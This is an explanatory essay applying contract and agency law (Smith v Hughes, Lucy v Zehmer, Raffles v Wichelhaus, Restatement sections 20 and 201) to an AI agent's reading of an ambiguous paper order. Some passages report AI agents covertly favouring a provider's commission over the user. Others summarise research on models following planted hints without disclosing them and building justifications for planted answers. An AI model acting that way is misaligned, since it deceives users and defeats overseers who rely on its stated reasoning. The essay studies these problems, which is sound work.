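# When an AI agent has correctly understood an instruction: what contract and agency law suggest

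## Instructions, meanings and the people involved

An AI agent is a software system, usually one that runs on a language model, that takes actions for a person, such as booking travel, sending email or buying goods. That person, whom lawyers call the principal, mostly gives it instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a good deal unsaid. People who send other people to act for them have always had this difficulty. Courts have long decided what words meant when two people understood them differently, and which of them bears the resulting loss. Most of their answers are in contract law and in agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf.

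The example throughout is one small purchase. An office manager tells an AI agent, "Order ten more of the usual paper." The supplier sells that paper in reams at $6 and in cartons of ten reams at $50. The manager doesn't specify which, so the order could cost $60 or $500. Real purchases have gone wrong on a similar scale. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

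The order raises three separate questions: which reading the AI agent should adopt, when it should confirm (ask the principal which meaning she intends, or whether to proceed, before acting), and who bears the loss if it gets the meaning wrong. Answering one does not answer the others. An AI agent may choose the likelier reading for good reasons and still be wrong, and then somebody who was not careless has to bear the $440 cost of unwanted paper. It may also guess carelessly and cause no loss, because the supplier takes the boxes back. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) envisages an AI that checks in with the user when the original commands do not settle what to do in a new situation. That addresses the second question but leaves open what the AI agent should do if it cannot reach the user.

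Most of the legal material here is English or American. Common law is the body of rules that judges build up by deciding cases. A Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of those rules on one subject. Judges need not follow it, but they often cite it as if it were law, according to H2O Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) of Contracts Excerpts*. The Uniform Law Commission drafts uniform acts as proposals for state legislation (Tung, *Where can I find Restatements, Uniform Acts, and Model Codes?*), and they have legal force only where a legislature enacts them. Other legal traditions have their own rules about instructions, but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that writing on AI agents relies heavily on the common-law approach and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

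### Four senses of "correct understanding"

The manager has ordered ten reams every month for a year, and the AI agent can see those orders. This month she is planning a large mailing, which she has mentioned to nobody, and she has cartons in mind. She has not calculated how much paper she needs. The mailing will use 20,000 sheets, which is forty reams of 500 sheets, or four cartons, and will cost $200.

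Matching the dictionary sense of an instruction's words is a weak test of understanding it. Ten reams pass that test, but so do ten cartons and, on a stubborn enough reading, ten sheets. The test rules out nine reams and a box of pens, but not much else. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. He cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also describes an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly, collecting points, without ever finishing the race.

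A second standard is what the speaker had in mind, which here means ten cartons and $500. Gabriel calls the difference between the two standards the "instruction-intention gap" and thinks researchers are right to work on closing it. He expects this to require something close to a complete model of human language, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Such a model would not help with the paper order, though, because nothing the AI agent could read showed that the manager was thinking of cartons. A human assistant with twenty years in the job would have missed it too.

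The third is objective meaning, which is what a reasonable person in the recipient's position would take the words to mean. With twelve identical orders on file, that person would take them to mean ten reams, for $60. Contract law mostly uses this standard, an approach lawyers call the objective theory.

The objective meaning of words can differ from their dictionary meaning even when the words are clear. In *Mannai Investment Company Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Company Ltd* (1997), a tenant could end a ten-year lease early only by a notice expiring on the third anniversary of its start, 13 January 1995, but the tenant's notice gave 12 January. A majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the notice was valid. Estates Gazette reported the majority's view that a reasonable recipient who knew the lease would have seen at once which day the tenant meant. Lord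 Goff dissented. He accepted that the tenant's intention was obvious but thought it irrelevant, because the lease specified what the notice must contain and the tenant had not used "the right key which alone is capable of turning the lock". Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, agreed in part, saying that if the lease had required a notice on blue paper, a notice on pink paper would not have been valid. Lord Goff's point has some force for software, which often deals with other systems through forms that accept only one format.

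A month later Lord Hoffmann stated the distinction in general terms in *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997). The meaning of words, he wrote, is "a matter of dictionaries and grammars", whereas the meaning of a document is what a reader with the relevant background would reasonably take the parties to have meant by those words. The dispute was over a compensation form that let investors keep "any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" against a building society. Under ordinary syntax, the clause seemed to cover claims of every kind. The majority read it as covering only claims that arose from rescinding, or cancelling, the mortgage. Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought his colleagues had invented a meaning rather than interpreted the clause. Judges who agree on the standard can therefore still disagree about how far background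 justifies departing from the text.

Lawyers also disagree about whether this standard applies only in law. Lord Nicholls, another Law Lord, has written that people in everyday life look for what a speaker actually intended, but that the law works differently. Stevens (2014) replies that people outside court settle the meaning of words just as judges do. Both descriptions seem to fit the office. A colleague who wants to be useful tries to work out what the manager is thinking, but if the wrong boxes arrive and the two argue about whose fault it was, they focus on what she said and what anybody would have taken it to mean.

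The last standard is the speaker's purpose. The manager needs paper for her mailing, and four cartons would serve that need better than the ten she has in mind. Gabriel notes that intentions can be misinformed, and he lists several goals for AI that go beyond intention, including doing what the principal would want if she were rational and informed. Contract law also gives some weight to purpose. A comment to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reprinted in H2O Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, allows a court to read even explicit language with a modification that fits the parties' shared principal purpose. But the words or circumstances must disclose that purpose, and the manager told no one about her mailing. Purpose also matters in ordinary cases. If she does want ten reams, a single carton holds the same ten for $50, and few managers would object to an AI agent that bought it and saved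 $10.

In the same office on the same morning, the four standards therefore point to almost anything with a ten in it, $500, $60 and $200. Gabriel's list covers instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, but has no separate place for objective meaning. "Expressed intentions" comes nearest, but he defines it by what the principal intends, which an AI agent often cannot see.

### Ambiguity, gap, misunderstanding and mistake

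People use these four words loosely for any instruction that goes wrong. Lawyers keep them apart, because different rules attach to each.

Words are ambiguous when they can reasonably have two or more distinct meanings. The paper order is ambiguous if the office has bought both reams and cartons in the past. Ten sheets would not count as a third meaning, because that reading is unreasonable.

A gap is a point that the instruction doesn't cover. Suppose the manager writes "Order ten reams of the usual paper", and the supplier offers both standard and next-day delivery. She has made clear what to order, but not which delivery option to choose. Riedl and Desai give the example of a person told to send a document by overnight mail, with no carrier named. Agency law lets that person choose the carrier, within reason.

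Contract law usually distinguishes interpretation, which is reading the words the parties used, from construction, which is supplying a term they left out. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) follow this division but doubt that the line falls where scholars have put it. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked lay readers and language models to predict it from the rest. The lay readers were right about half the time, twice what chance would give, and the models 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps are rarer than lawyers suppose. A seven-word order has hardly any other text to predict from, though an AI agent with access to past orders and email may be able to use those instead. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen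 something idiosyncratic. Relying on habit is therefore riskier when the missing term is idiosyncratic, as the month of the mailing is.

In a misunderstanding, two people attach different meanings to the same words. Suppose an AI agent forwards a manager's order for "ten of the usual" to a supplier. The manager means reams, but the clerk who takes the order deals mainly with bulk accounts and takes it to mean cartons. Neither has any fact wrong, since the supplier sells both. In *Misunderstanding and Mistake*, a podcast for law students, Martin draws the same contrast, saying that each person's belief matches the facts but not the other person's belief.

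The variant uses a human clerk because the definition needs two people. People disagree about whether an AI agent attaches a meaning to anything. Arbel and Hoffman cite the legal scholar James Toomey, who argues that such systems cannot intend to make a contract, just as a cloud that happens to spell out a sentence cannot intend to send a message. Objective meaning has a practical advantage here because a court can compare what the AI agent did with what a reasonable recipient would have understood, without deciding whether the software understood anything.

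A mistake is a false belief about the facts on which an instruction or contract rests. The manager writes "Order ten cartons of the usual paper" because she believes the storeroom is empty, but it holds thirty cartons. The AI agent understands her correctly, and the purchase still wastes $500. FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an entry from a legal encyclopedia, adds that the term refers to what a party believes when making the contract, not to the party's acts. An AI agent clicking the wrong button is therefore not a mistake in this sense.

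The difference affects what an AI agent could usefully ask. Asking "Reams or cartons?" clears up the ambiguity. The manager with the full storeroom would confidently answer "cartons" to the same question and nothing would change, so she needed somebody to ask about the stock instead.

### Three relationships

The nearest legal model for the manager's dealings with the AI agent is the relationship between a principal and a representative, meaning a person who acts for another. (Lawyers call that person an "agent", but this report uses the word only for AI agents and in quotations.) Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the representative must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Software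 fits this model badly because it is not a person and cannot consent. Riedl and Desai also point out that the law disciplines human representatives with financial and even criminal penalties, which have no effect on a program. Agency law can still describe how a good representative would read the order. Any later claim for money must be made against a person or a company, and the obvious candidate is often the provider, the company that builds or supplies the AI agent.

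The supplier is the third party, an outsider with whom the AI agent deals on the manager's behalf. When a human representative acts within his authority and says whom he acts for, the resulting contract binds the principal and the third party, but not the representative. The manager's instruction to the AI agent, "ten more of the usual paper", is ambiguous, but the order the AI agent may have sent the supplier, "10 cartons, $500", is not. Each message has its own recipient with its own background knowledge, so the objective meaning of the instruction can be ten reams while the objective meaning of the order is ten cartons.

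The manager also has a contract with the provider, typically on terms the provider wrote, and the provider can influence how the AI agent interprets her instructions. Companies that deploy language models commonly add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which the user does not see. Riedl and Desai describe OpenAI's published specification of February 2025 as ranking the deploying platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. They imagine an AI agent that finds the same item at $450 and at $425 and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. Ambiguity makes such steering hard to detect. If the provider earned a commission on paper sales and the AI agent slightly favoured cartons, each order would still look like an honest guess.

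The relationship matters because contract law and agency law developed for different people. Contract rules suit parties who each bargain in their own interests. Without agency, the parties' responsibilities end "at the border of the contract", according to a Boise State University textbook. Agency rules are for a representative who has agreed to put another's interests first, and the duty to follow lawful instructions is part of that loyalty. A supplier who receives a plain order for ten cartons can usually deliver them and send the bill without considering whether an office of six people needs 50,000 sheets. A representative who placed that order could not defend himself so easily by pointing to the word "ten". A contract rule that lets the supplier hold the manager to her words therefore does not necessarily let her own AI agent do the same.

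## The objective theory: judging understanding from the outside

A supplier who delivers ten cartons and bills the manager for them is relying on the objective theory of contract. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes put the theory most starkly when he wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs" and not on two minds sharing one intention. Hoffman, who teaches contracts, quotes the line in the blog post *Agentic...Zombies?* and adds that it is not quite the law.

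If Holmes was right, people could tell whether an AI agent had understood an instruction without looking inside it. That would be useful, because nobody can see very clearly inside one. The two cases students usually read on the subject only partly support his view.

### The oats and the farm

In the English case, a farmer named Smith brought a sample of oats to Hughes, a racehorse trainer, who ordered 40 to 50 quarters (an old grain measure) at 34 shillings a quarter, according to LawTeacher's *Smith v Hughes* (2018). Hughes believed he was buying old oats. The oats were new, as Smith knew, and Hughes refused to take them. A jury sided with Hughes, but the Court of Queen's Bench ordered a new trial because one of the questions put to the jury might have misled it.

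In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), Mr Justice Blackburn stated a rule that lawyers still quote. If a man behaves so that a reasonable man would believe he is agreeing to the other party's terms, and the other party contracts "upon that belief", the first man is bound as if he had meant to agree, whatever his real intention. According to the headnote in ICLR's *Smith v. Hughes*, the official law report, a buyer also cannot escape the contract merely because the seller silently let him deceive himself.

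The outcome depends on what Hughes was wrong about. If he only thought the oats were old, the contract still bound him. The result would have been different if he thought Smith was promising him old oats and Smith knew he thought so. vLex's *Smith v Hughes*, an entry in a case-law database, quotes a 2011 English appeal judgment for the rule that a party who knows which terms the other means to offer cannot hold him to different ones. The distinction is subtle, and the speaker in OUP's *Audio recording 2.2 transcript*, made to accompany a textbook, calls it a "really hard case" and says judges find it difficult too.

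The American case began over drinks on 20 December 1952. W. O. Lucy bet A. H. Zehmer that he wouldn't sell the Ferguson farm, 471.6 acres in Dinwiddie County, Virginia, for $50,000. Zehmer said he would, and wrote this on a restaurant check. StudyBuddyPro's *Lucy v Zehmer*, a brief for law students, gives the details. The two men discussed the farm for forty minutes. Lucy made Zehmer rewrite the note with "we" instead of "I" and had Mrs Zehmer sign it too. He then offered $5 to bind the deal, but Zehmer declined and said the signatures were enough. The next day Lucy sold a half share to his brother, and on Monday he hired a lawyer to inspect the title. When Lucy wrote in January that he was ready to pay, Zehmer replied that the agreement had been a joke.

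Lucy sued and lost at trial, but in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed and enforced the sale. Zehmer had described himself and Lucy as "two doggoned drunks bluffing", but Judge Buchanan wrote for the court that a contract does not require the parties' "mental assent". Zehmer's words and conduct had looked like an agreement to sell, and nobody had told Lucy it was a joke.

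Holmes's version leaves out half the test. As Hoffman points out, both a reasonable person and Lucy himself had to think the deal was serious. If Lucy had seen that Zehmer was joking, he could not have enforced the note, however earnest it looked on paper. Blackburn's phrase "upon that belief" has the same effect in England. The limit makes sense if the point of the rule is to protect people who rely on what others say, because someone who knew it was a joke has not relied on it. Hoffman teaches *Lucy* as open to attack on this ground. Lucy brought a witness and liquor, rushed to formalise the deal the next day and offered that odd $5, all of which might suggest that he doubted the deal was serious. Hoffman concedes that each of these facts can also be argued the other way.

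So the theory disregards what the speaker privately intended, but not what the listener privately believed. In the paper order, the manager is the speaker and the AI agent is the listener. Anyone who argues that an AI agent's "mind" is irrelevant therefore has to take a rule that judges made for the speaker and apply it to the listener.

### The argument applied to an AI agent

Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

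1. The correct reading of an instruction is its objective meaning.
2. What a recipient does shows which reading it has adopted.
3. A recipient that does what a reasonable recipient would do has understood the instruction, whatever goes on inside it.
4. With twelve monthly orders for ten reams on file, a reasonable recipient of "Order ten more of the usual paper" would order ten reams, and the AI agent orders ten reams.
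5. The AI agent has therefore understood the instruction.

Premise 1 comes from contract law, though agency law may require more of someone who works for the manager. Premise 2 is roughly true, but a single act often fits more than one reading of the instruction. An order for one carton could come from an AI agent that understood "ten reams" and noticed that a carton was $10 cheaper, or from one that dropped a zero.

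The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which neither case supports directly. *Smith v Hughes* and *Lucy* are about what a speaker is responsible for, and neither court had to decide whether a listener who acts correctly has thereby understood. The best support comes from *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), which argues that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never a description of anybody's inner life. Some AI systems build internal representations of the world that help them plan, but *The Phantom Agent* calls the question of whether that amounts to understanding in the philosophical sense "beside the point for law". On this view premise 3 is a definition, and the way to test it is to apply it to awkward cases.

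Suppose the AI agent tries to look up the office's past orders and a software fault returns another customer's file. That customer also buys ten reams of the same paper every month, so the order is right. The supplier sees nothing wrong, and the manager owes $60. In *Contracts Formed by Software*, Ooi compares several theories of why she would owe it. He separates "passive" software, which relays a person's decision, from "active" software, which itself decides whether to contract and on what terms. One theory treats both as tools and holds the user to whatever they produce, even when they malfunction. Ooi finds that too harsh. He would have users agree in advance to any contract the software makes within limits they have set, and would deal with unintended results through the law of mistake. Ten reams of the usual paper fall within any sensible limits, so the manager has to pay under either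 theory, and neither requires a finding that the software understood her.

Few people would say that the AI agent understood the instruction, since it chose the right paper by looking at another office's orders. A defender of premise 3 can answer that "conduct" should cover more than the final order. A reasonable recipient would have looked at this office's orders, so the AI agent's conduct did not match. That answer seems fair, and anyone with a log of the files the AI agent opened could check which office's orders it used.

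In a harder case, the log shows no mistake. The AI agent opens the right file, finds the twelve orders and buys ten reams. But it would have bought ten cartons if the manager had written "Get another ten of our regular paper", even though no reasonable person would see a difference between the two sentences. The agent took every step a reasonable recipient would have taken, yet it seems wrong to say that it understood, because it would have got the other wording wrong.

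We could only guess whether a human clerk would have acted the same way if the instruction had been worded differently. With software, the provider can test this by running it again on other wordings, many times if the answers vary. Premise 3 can then be repaired a second time to say that an AI agent has understood an instruction if it does what a reasonable recipient would do, acts on the information that would have guided such a person, and would do the same under any wording that such a person would treat as equivalent. This still judges understanding from the outside, since a tester can change the wording or the order history and observe what the agent does. It also makes understanding a matter of degree, since an agent that gets 97 of 100 rewordings right has presumably understood something.

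Gervais and Nay report an experiment of roughly this kind. They told an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, and over fifty trials they introduced obstacles such as missing software components, refused file permissions and a configuration file that became corrupted halfway through. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different task. A pattern over fifty trials is much better evidence than one correct purchase. The instruction was clear, though, so the result shows persistence, not skill at interpreting an ambiguous request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation of the results "with minimal human steering", which is a reason to check the findings again.

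The repaired premise is a better account of understanding than the original, but it is further from what courts do, because judges rule on one exchange. Lucy did not have to show that Zehmer would have signed a differently worded note. Similarly, the manager has no complaint about this order if she received ten reams of the right paper, even if the AI agent fails on some other wording. But that failure matters more than the correct order when she is deciding whether to let the agent place next month's order unsupervised.

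### Whether contract law needs a mind

Gervais and Nay wrote during a dispute about the objective theory itself. In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) uses AI to attack the strong version of the theory. He argues by reductio, accepting the theory for the sake of argument to show that it leads to an absurd result. In his example, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts, with no person taking any interest in either. A reasonable onlooker would see an offer and an acceptance, so under the strong version there is a contract and the state should enforce it, which Toomey thinks nobody could seriously want.

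Toomey has two grounds, in Hoffman's summary. The first is doubt about whether words mean anything when nobody is trying to communicate. The second is that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, autonomy and reliance, always lead back to the mental states of persons, as Toomey argues. He therefore adopts the legal scholar Larry Solan's view that the objective theory is a rule of evidence. On this view, the judges gave Zehmer's story no weight because a man who regrets a sale has a motive to invent one. They still cared what the parties had actually agreed, and relied on outward signs as the most reliable way to find out.

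Toomey's account treats outward signs as evidence of a real agreement, which explains why a buyer who knew about the joke should lose. The strong version cannot explain this, because if only outward signs mattered, it should make no difference whether Lucy believed in the sale. But Toomey's account also undermines the argument about AI agents, since conduct cannot be evidence of a state of mind in something that has no mind. On his view, the manager's order still has a correct reading, because she meant something by it, but the question of whether the AI agent understood her has no answer, or at least none that contract law can supply.

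Gervais and Nay reject the premise that a contract must have somebody's mind behind it. They write that contract law "has never treated intent as an inner mental state", citing *Lucy* as the leading example, and point out that corporations have no minds but routinely make contracts. In their account, the law requires an act of assent that can be attributed to a party able to bear responsibility for it, and statutes already attribute an automated system's acts to its user. For the paper order, that means the manager's business has bought whatever its AI agent ordered from the supplier while acting within its authority.

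"Never" goes too far, since *Lucy* itself depends partly on what Lucy believed. Hoffman makes this reply in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* and thinks Gervais and Nay are right "some but not all the time". He agrees with Toomey about the theory, but doubts that courts will often see two language models with no one behind them. In likely disputes, someone has deployed the AI agent without approving the particular deal, and a supplier has shipped goods relying on that deal. The supplier's reliance is then a human reason to enforce the contract. Hoffman also worries that, if "my agent did it, not me" worked as a defence, companies would deploy AI agents more aggressively and disclaim more.

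His most useful contribution is to separate whether a party is bound from what it is bound to, two questions the others tend to treat as one. Suppose the manager's AI agent sends the supplier's sales software an order for "ten of the usual", and the software accepts. Gervais and Nay have a good explanation of why there is a contract, since both businesses deployed these systems in order to trade, but it doesn't settle whether the contract is for reams or cartons. When the words fit both, Hoffman says, courts at least sometimes look for what these particular parties understood. They may question the person who drafted the words, and any human agents she left the wording to. If that fails, a court can fall back on tie-breaking rules or even find that there was no contract, as in *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, where two ships had the same name.

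An AI agent's explanation of its own decision is poor evidence at this stage. Older trading programs gave the same output for the same input, so a court could reconstruct their decisions. When today's AI agents are asked why they agreed to a term, they produce what Hoffman calls "a fresh sentence, composed in the asking", and they may produce a different one if asked again.

It is uncertain how often this matters, and Hoffman suspects that the cases are few. He also considers a way around the problem, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of legal interpretation to a chain novel, in which each writer has to continue the story so that it fits the earlier chapters as well as possible. A court could likewise interpret a deal from past dealings and the customs of the trade, without asking what anybody had in mind. That would work for the manager and her regular supplier, who have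 twelve past orders, but two AI agents that meet once, overnight, with loose instructions, have no past dealings for a court to use.

### What could prove what an AI agent understood

Suppose ten cartons arrive, the manager complains, and the provider replies that its AI agent had good grounds for reading the order that way. Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of evidence that could bear on this claim. A provenance record lists the instructions the agent received, what it had authority to do, the tools it used and what it committed to, with each entry timestamped and signed. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did. He thinks companies have nearly solved the problem of keeping provenance records, but he is not sure that fidelity records exist for most current AI systems.

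The provenance record is enough for some disputes. If it shows that the AI agent opened another customer's file, or no file at all, the provider's claim about good grounds is hard to defend. If it shows that the AI agent opened the right file and then ordered cartons, the manager can argue that no reasonable recipient would have done so after seeing those twelve orders. Neither argument requires anyone to know what the AI agent was thinking. The record is less helpful if the manager suspects that something else influenced the choice, such as a commission on cartons mentioned in the provider's standing instructions.

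The obvious place to look for that is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many language models write before they answer. Researchers test how far to trust it by planting a hint and, if the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in early tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 multiple-choice questions and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

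Two of Young's other findings are relevant to how a court might use such text. A keyword count found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their answers, so somebody who reads only the AI agent's final message, as the manager probably would, learns much less than somebody who has the full reasoning. The measurements are also rough, since the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young scored the same cases by three methods.

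The problem persists in newer models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could normally answer. They put a wrong answer in the data surrounding the question as a hint, and every model chose that answer more often than it did without the hint. They then measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for the two most transparent models and 38 for GPT-5.5.

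More encouragingly, the same study found that when the hint was a puzzle the model had to solve to get the planted answer, unmentioned use of the hint fell close to the no-hint level for most models. A model that cannot do the working silently has to write it down, where a reader can see it. But reading "the usual paper" as reams or cartons takes hardly any working, so it probably resembles the simple hints more than the puzzles. Models also differ in how much they can do silently. Written reasoning greatly improved most models' multiplication of long numbers, but it added at most 12 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy.

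Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, ran the experiment closest to the paper order. They gave fifteen open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings or level of expertise. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, as it would when an AI agent looks something up. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers then checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

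All fifteen models recorded that decision less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The share of cases in which a model followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Both conditions apply to an AI agent that works out what "usual" means from a file of old orders. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the difference between tool results and user messages for only seven of the fifteen, and for some of those mainly because they became less open about what the user had told them. The preferences tested were political leanings, and an AI agent may be more open about a stationery purchase.

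Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning helps an outsider. They had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge from transcripts whether a preference had shaped an answer, with accuracy scored so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With the reasoning included, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning improved its score by 0.01 to 0.02 for preferences in the user's message and made no detectable difference for preferences that came from a tool. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, got a small benefit in both settings. On these figures, a court that had the instructions, the retrieved files and the final order would lose little without the AI agent's stated reasons.

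The AI agent's stated reasons still have some value as evidence. Most of these tests measure how often a model fails to mention an influence, and silence is weak evidence that the influence was absent. If the agent's reasoning does mention the commission on cartons, the manager has something worth showing to a judge. A respectable explanation deserves more suspicion. Dhoot and colleagues studied one family of models at successive stages of training and found that, at one stage, a model that took the planted answer tended to construct a justification for it and present the result as its own insight.

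Businesses could also agree to keep such material out of court. Hoffman drafts a clause, partly in jest, that makes the final order conclusive and excludes prompts, logs and reasoning as evidence of what the order's terms mean. The clause still allows that material to be used to prove fraud or to decide whether an AI agent exceeded its authority. This might be sensible between the manager and the supplier, because neither could see the other's logs when they made the deal. A similar clause in the manager's contract with the provider would be much worse for her, because her case depends entirely on the instruction and the order history.

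Testing how an AI agent behaves when its inputs change gives better evidence of its reasons than its own account does. In all these experiments, the researchers learned what had influenced a model by comparing its answers with and without the hint. The parties to a dispute could likewise rerun the paper order with the commission removed from the standing instructions, or with twelve past orders for cartons in place of the reams, and see whether the purchase changed. They would need many runs because the answers vary, and the results would show how the AI agent tends to behave, not exactly what happened that morning. They would also need the same version of the model, with the same instructions and data. The provider normally has these and the manager does not, so in a dispute between them, the provider holds the best evidence.

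## When two people attach different meanings to the same words

The objective theory gives a clear answer when every reasonable recipient would read the words the same way, but not when two readings are both reasonable and the speaker and listener have each settled on a different one. American law deals with that situation in two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Section 20, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formation*, covers whether two people who misunderstood each other have a contract at all. Section 201, in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, covers whose meaning governs the contract's terms. Both use nearly the same test, which depends on what each person knew, or had reason to know, about the other's meaning.

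### Who knew what

A court following these sections first asks whether the two people meant the same thing. If they did, their shared meaning governs, even if it differs from the dictionary meaning. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", but both parties know that their trade treats 49.5 per cent as equivalent, so the seller can deliver scraps with 49.5 per cent protein.

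If the two people meant materially different things, the court considers what each of them knew. If one knew what the other meant, and the other did not know there was a difference, the unsuspecting person's meaning prevails. If neither knew, the court compares what they had reason to know, and the meaning of a person who had no reason to suspect a difference prevails over that of one who did. Actual knowledge outweighs reason to know, so someone who noticed the difference and kept quiet cannot defend himself by saying that the other should have noticed it too. In the remaining cases, neither has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no contract.

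A person has reason to know something if he has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, even if he doesn't infer it himself. This test suits software fairly well, because a log can record what information an AI agent had when it placed the order.

The table applies the test to the instruction "Order ten more of the usual paper", treating the AI agent for now as if it had bargained with the manager. In every row except the first, she means cartons and the agent takes her to mean reams.

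| What they knew | The paper order | Whose meaning prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Both meant the same | Both mean reams, although the supplier's catalogue treats the carton as the standard size | The shared meaning: reams |
| The AI agent knew her meaning | It has read her note saying "we need ten cartons", and orders reams anyway | The manager's: cartons |
| Only the AI agent had reason to know | She is new and has never seen the past orders; it has opened her email about a mailing far too big for ten reams | The manager's: cartons |
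| Only the manager had reason to know | She placed twelve orders for reams herself and told nobody about the mailing | The AI agent's: reams |
| Neither had reason to know | She is new and has seen only cartons in the storeroom; its records show only reams | Neither |
| Both had reason to know | The file holds six orders for reams and six for cartons, and both have seen it | Neither |

In the original story the manager had placed the twelve orders and kept the mailing to herself, so she has to accept ten reams. A Missouri court applied the same rule to an employer in *Embry v. Hargadine* (1907), which Open Casebook also reprints. Embry ran the sample department of a dry goods wholesaler, and his yearly contract had expired. By his account, he told the company's president that he would quit immediately unless he got another year, and the president replied, "Go ahead, you're all right", and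 told him not to worry. The president, who was preparing for a stockholders' meeting, remembered putting him off. The company dismissed Embry in the new year. The court held that if Embry's account was true and he took the reply as a yes, he had a contract, whatever the president had privately intended.

When both sides had reason to know that they might understand a term differently, courts do not always release them from the contract. Colfax, an envelope manufacturer, had accepted a labour agreement with a term about 60-inch presses, and a dispute arose over how it applied to a 78-inch press. Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, distinguished between an ambiguous contract, which somebody must interpret, and one that represents no agreement, which a court can only cancel. He treated this contract as ambiguous and left its meaning to an arbitrator, according to Lexplug's *Colfax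 Envelope Corp. v. Local No. 458-3M*, a brief for law students. The doubt was obvious from the wording, and Colfax had accepted the term without asking what it meant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ambiguities*, from an archived manual, similarly describes a "glaring" ambiguity as one that puts a reasonable contractor on notice.

This is hard to reconcile with section 20, which on its face means there is no contract when each side had reason to know the other's meaning. But it makes sense as a rule against gambling on an ambiguous word and then asking to cancel when the gamble fails. An AI agent that saw six orders supporting each meaning and ordered reams without raising the ambiguity with anyone would be in much the same position as Colfax.

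### Two ships named Peerless

The classic case in which neither meaning prevailed is the Court of Exchequer's *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864). The buyers had agreed to buy 125 bales of Surat cotton "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship. The seller offered only cotton from the December ship and sued when the buyers refused it.

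The seller's lawyer argued that any *Peerless* would do, because the ship was named only so that the contract would end if it was lost. Chief Baron Pollock objected that this was like a contract for wine from a particular estate when two estates have the same name, and Baron Martin thought the seller was imposing a different contract from the one the buyers had made. Mellish, for the buyers, then argued that if each side had meant a different ship, there was no *consensus ad idem*, or agreement on the same thing. The judges stopped him and found for the buyers without giving reasons, so the rule that students learn from the case comes from Mellish's argument. Nobody had to prove which ship anyone had in mind, because the seller's objection was that the buyers' story would be no defence even if it was true.

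The contract for cotton arriving on the Peerless from Bombay "seemed clear enough" until a second ship of that name turned up, as a federal appeals court later observed in an opinion available on Justia. Nobody could have found the ambiguity by studying the contract's wording, because it arose from the existence of two ships. An AI agent asked for "the usual" paper has the same difficulty if it has only ever seen one kind in the file.

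The two parties' meanings must also actually conflict. Palmer (1966), in *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation*, considers a buyer who has never heard of either ship and does not care which one brings his cotton. Palmer thinks there would almost certainly be a contract, since the parties only failed to agree on a detail. Many instructions are like this. A manager who just wants paper, and has never thought about reams and cartons, has left that detail for the AI agent to decide.

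An Idaho appeal, *Konic International Corporation v. Spokane Computer Services, Inc.* (1985), is closer to the paper order. An employee of Spokane Computer was looking for a surge protector. Several he had found, at $50 to $200, did not meet the company's needs, so he asked a Konic salesman the price of another. The salesman said "fifty-six twenty", meaning $5,620. The employee understood $56.20, got approval for that amount and telephoned the order. Konic shipped the device and Spokane installed it. Spokane's president came back from holiday the next day, saw that the parts alone were worth more than $56, and had it switched off. Two weeks later somebody compared the invoice with the purchase order and found the discrepancy.

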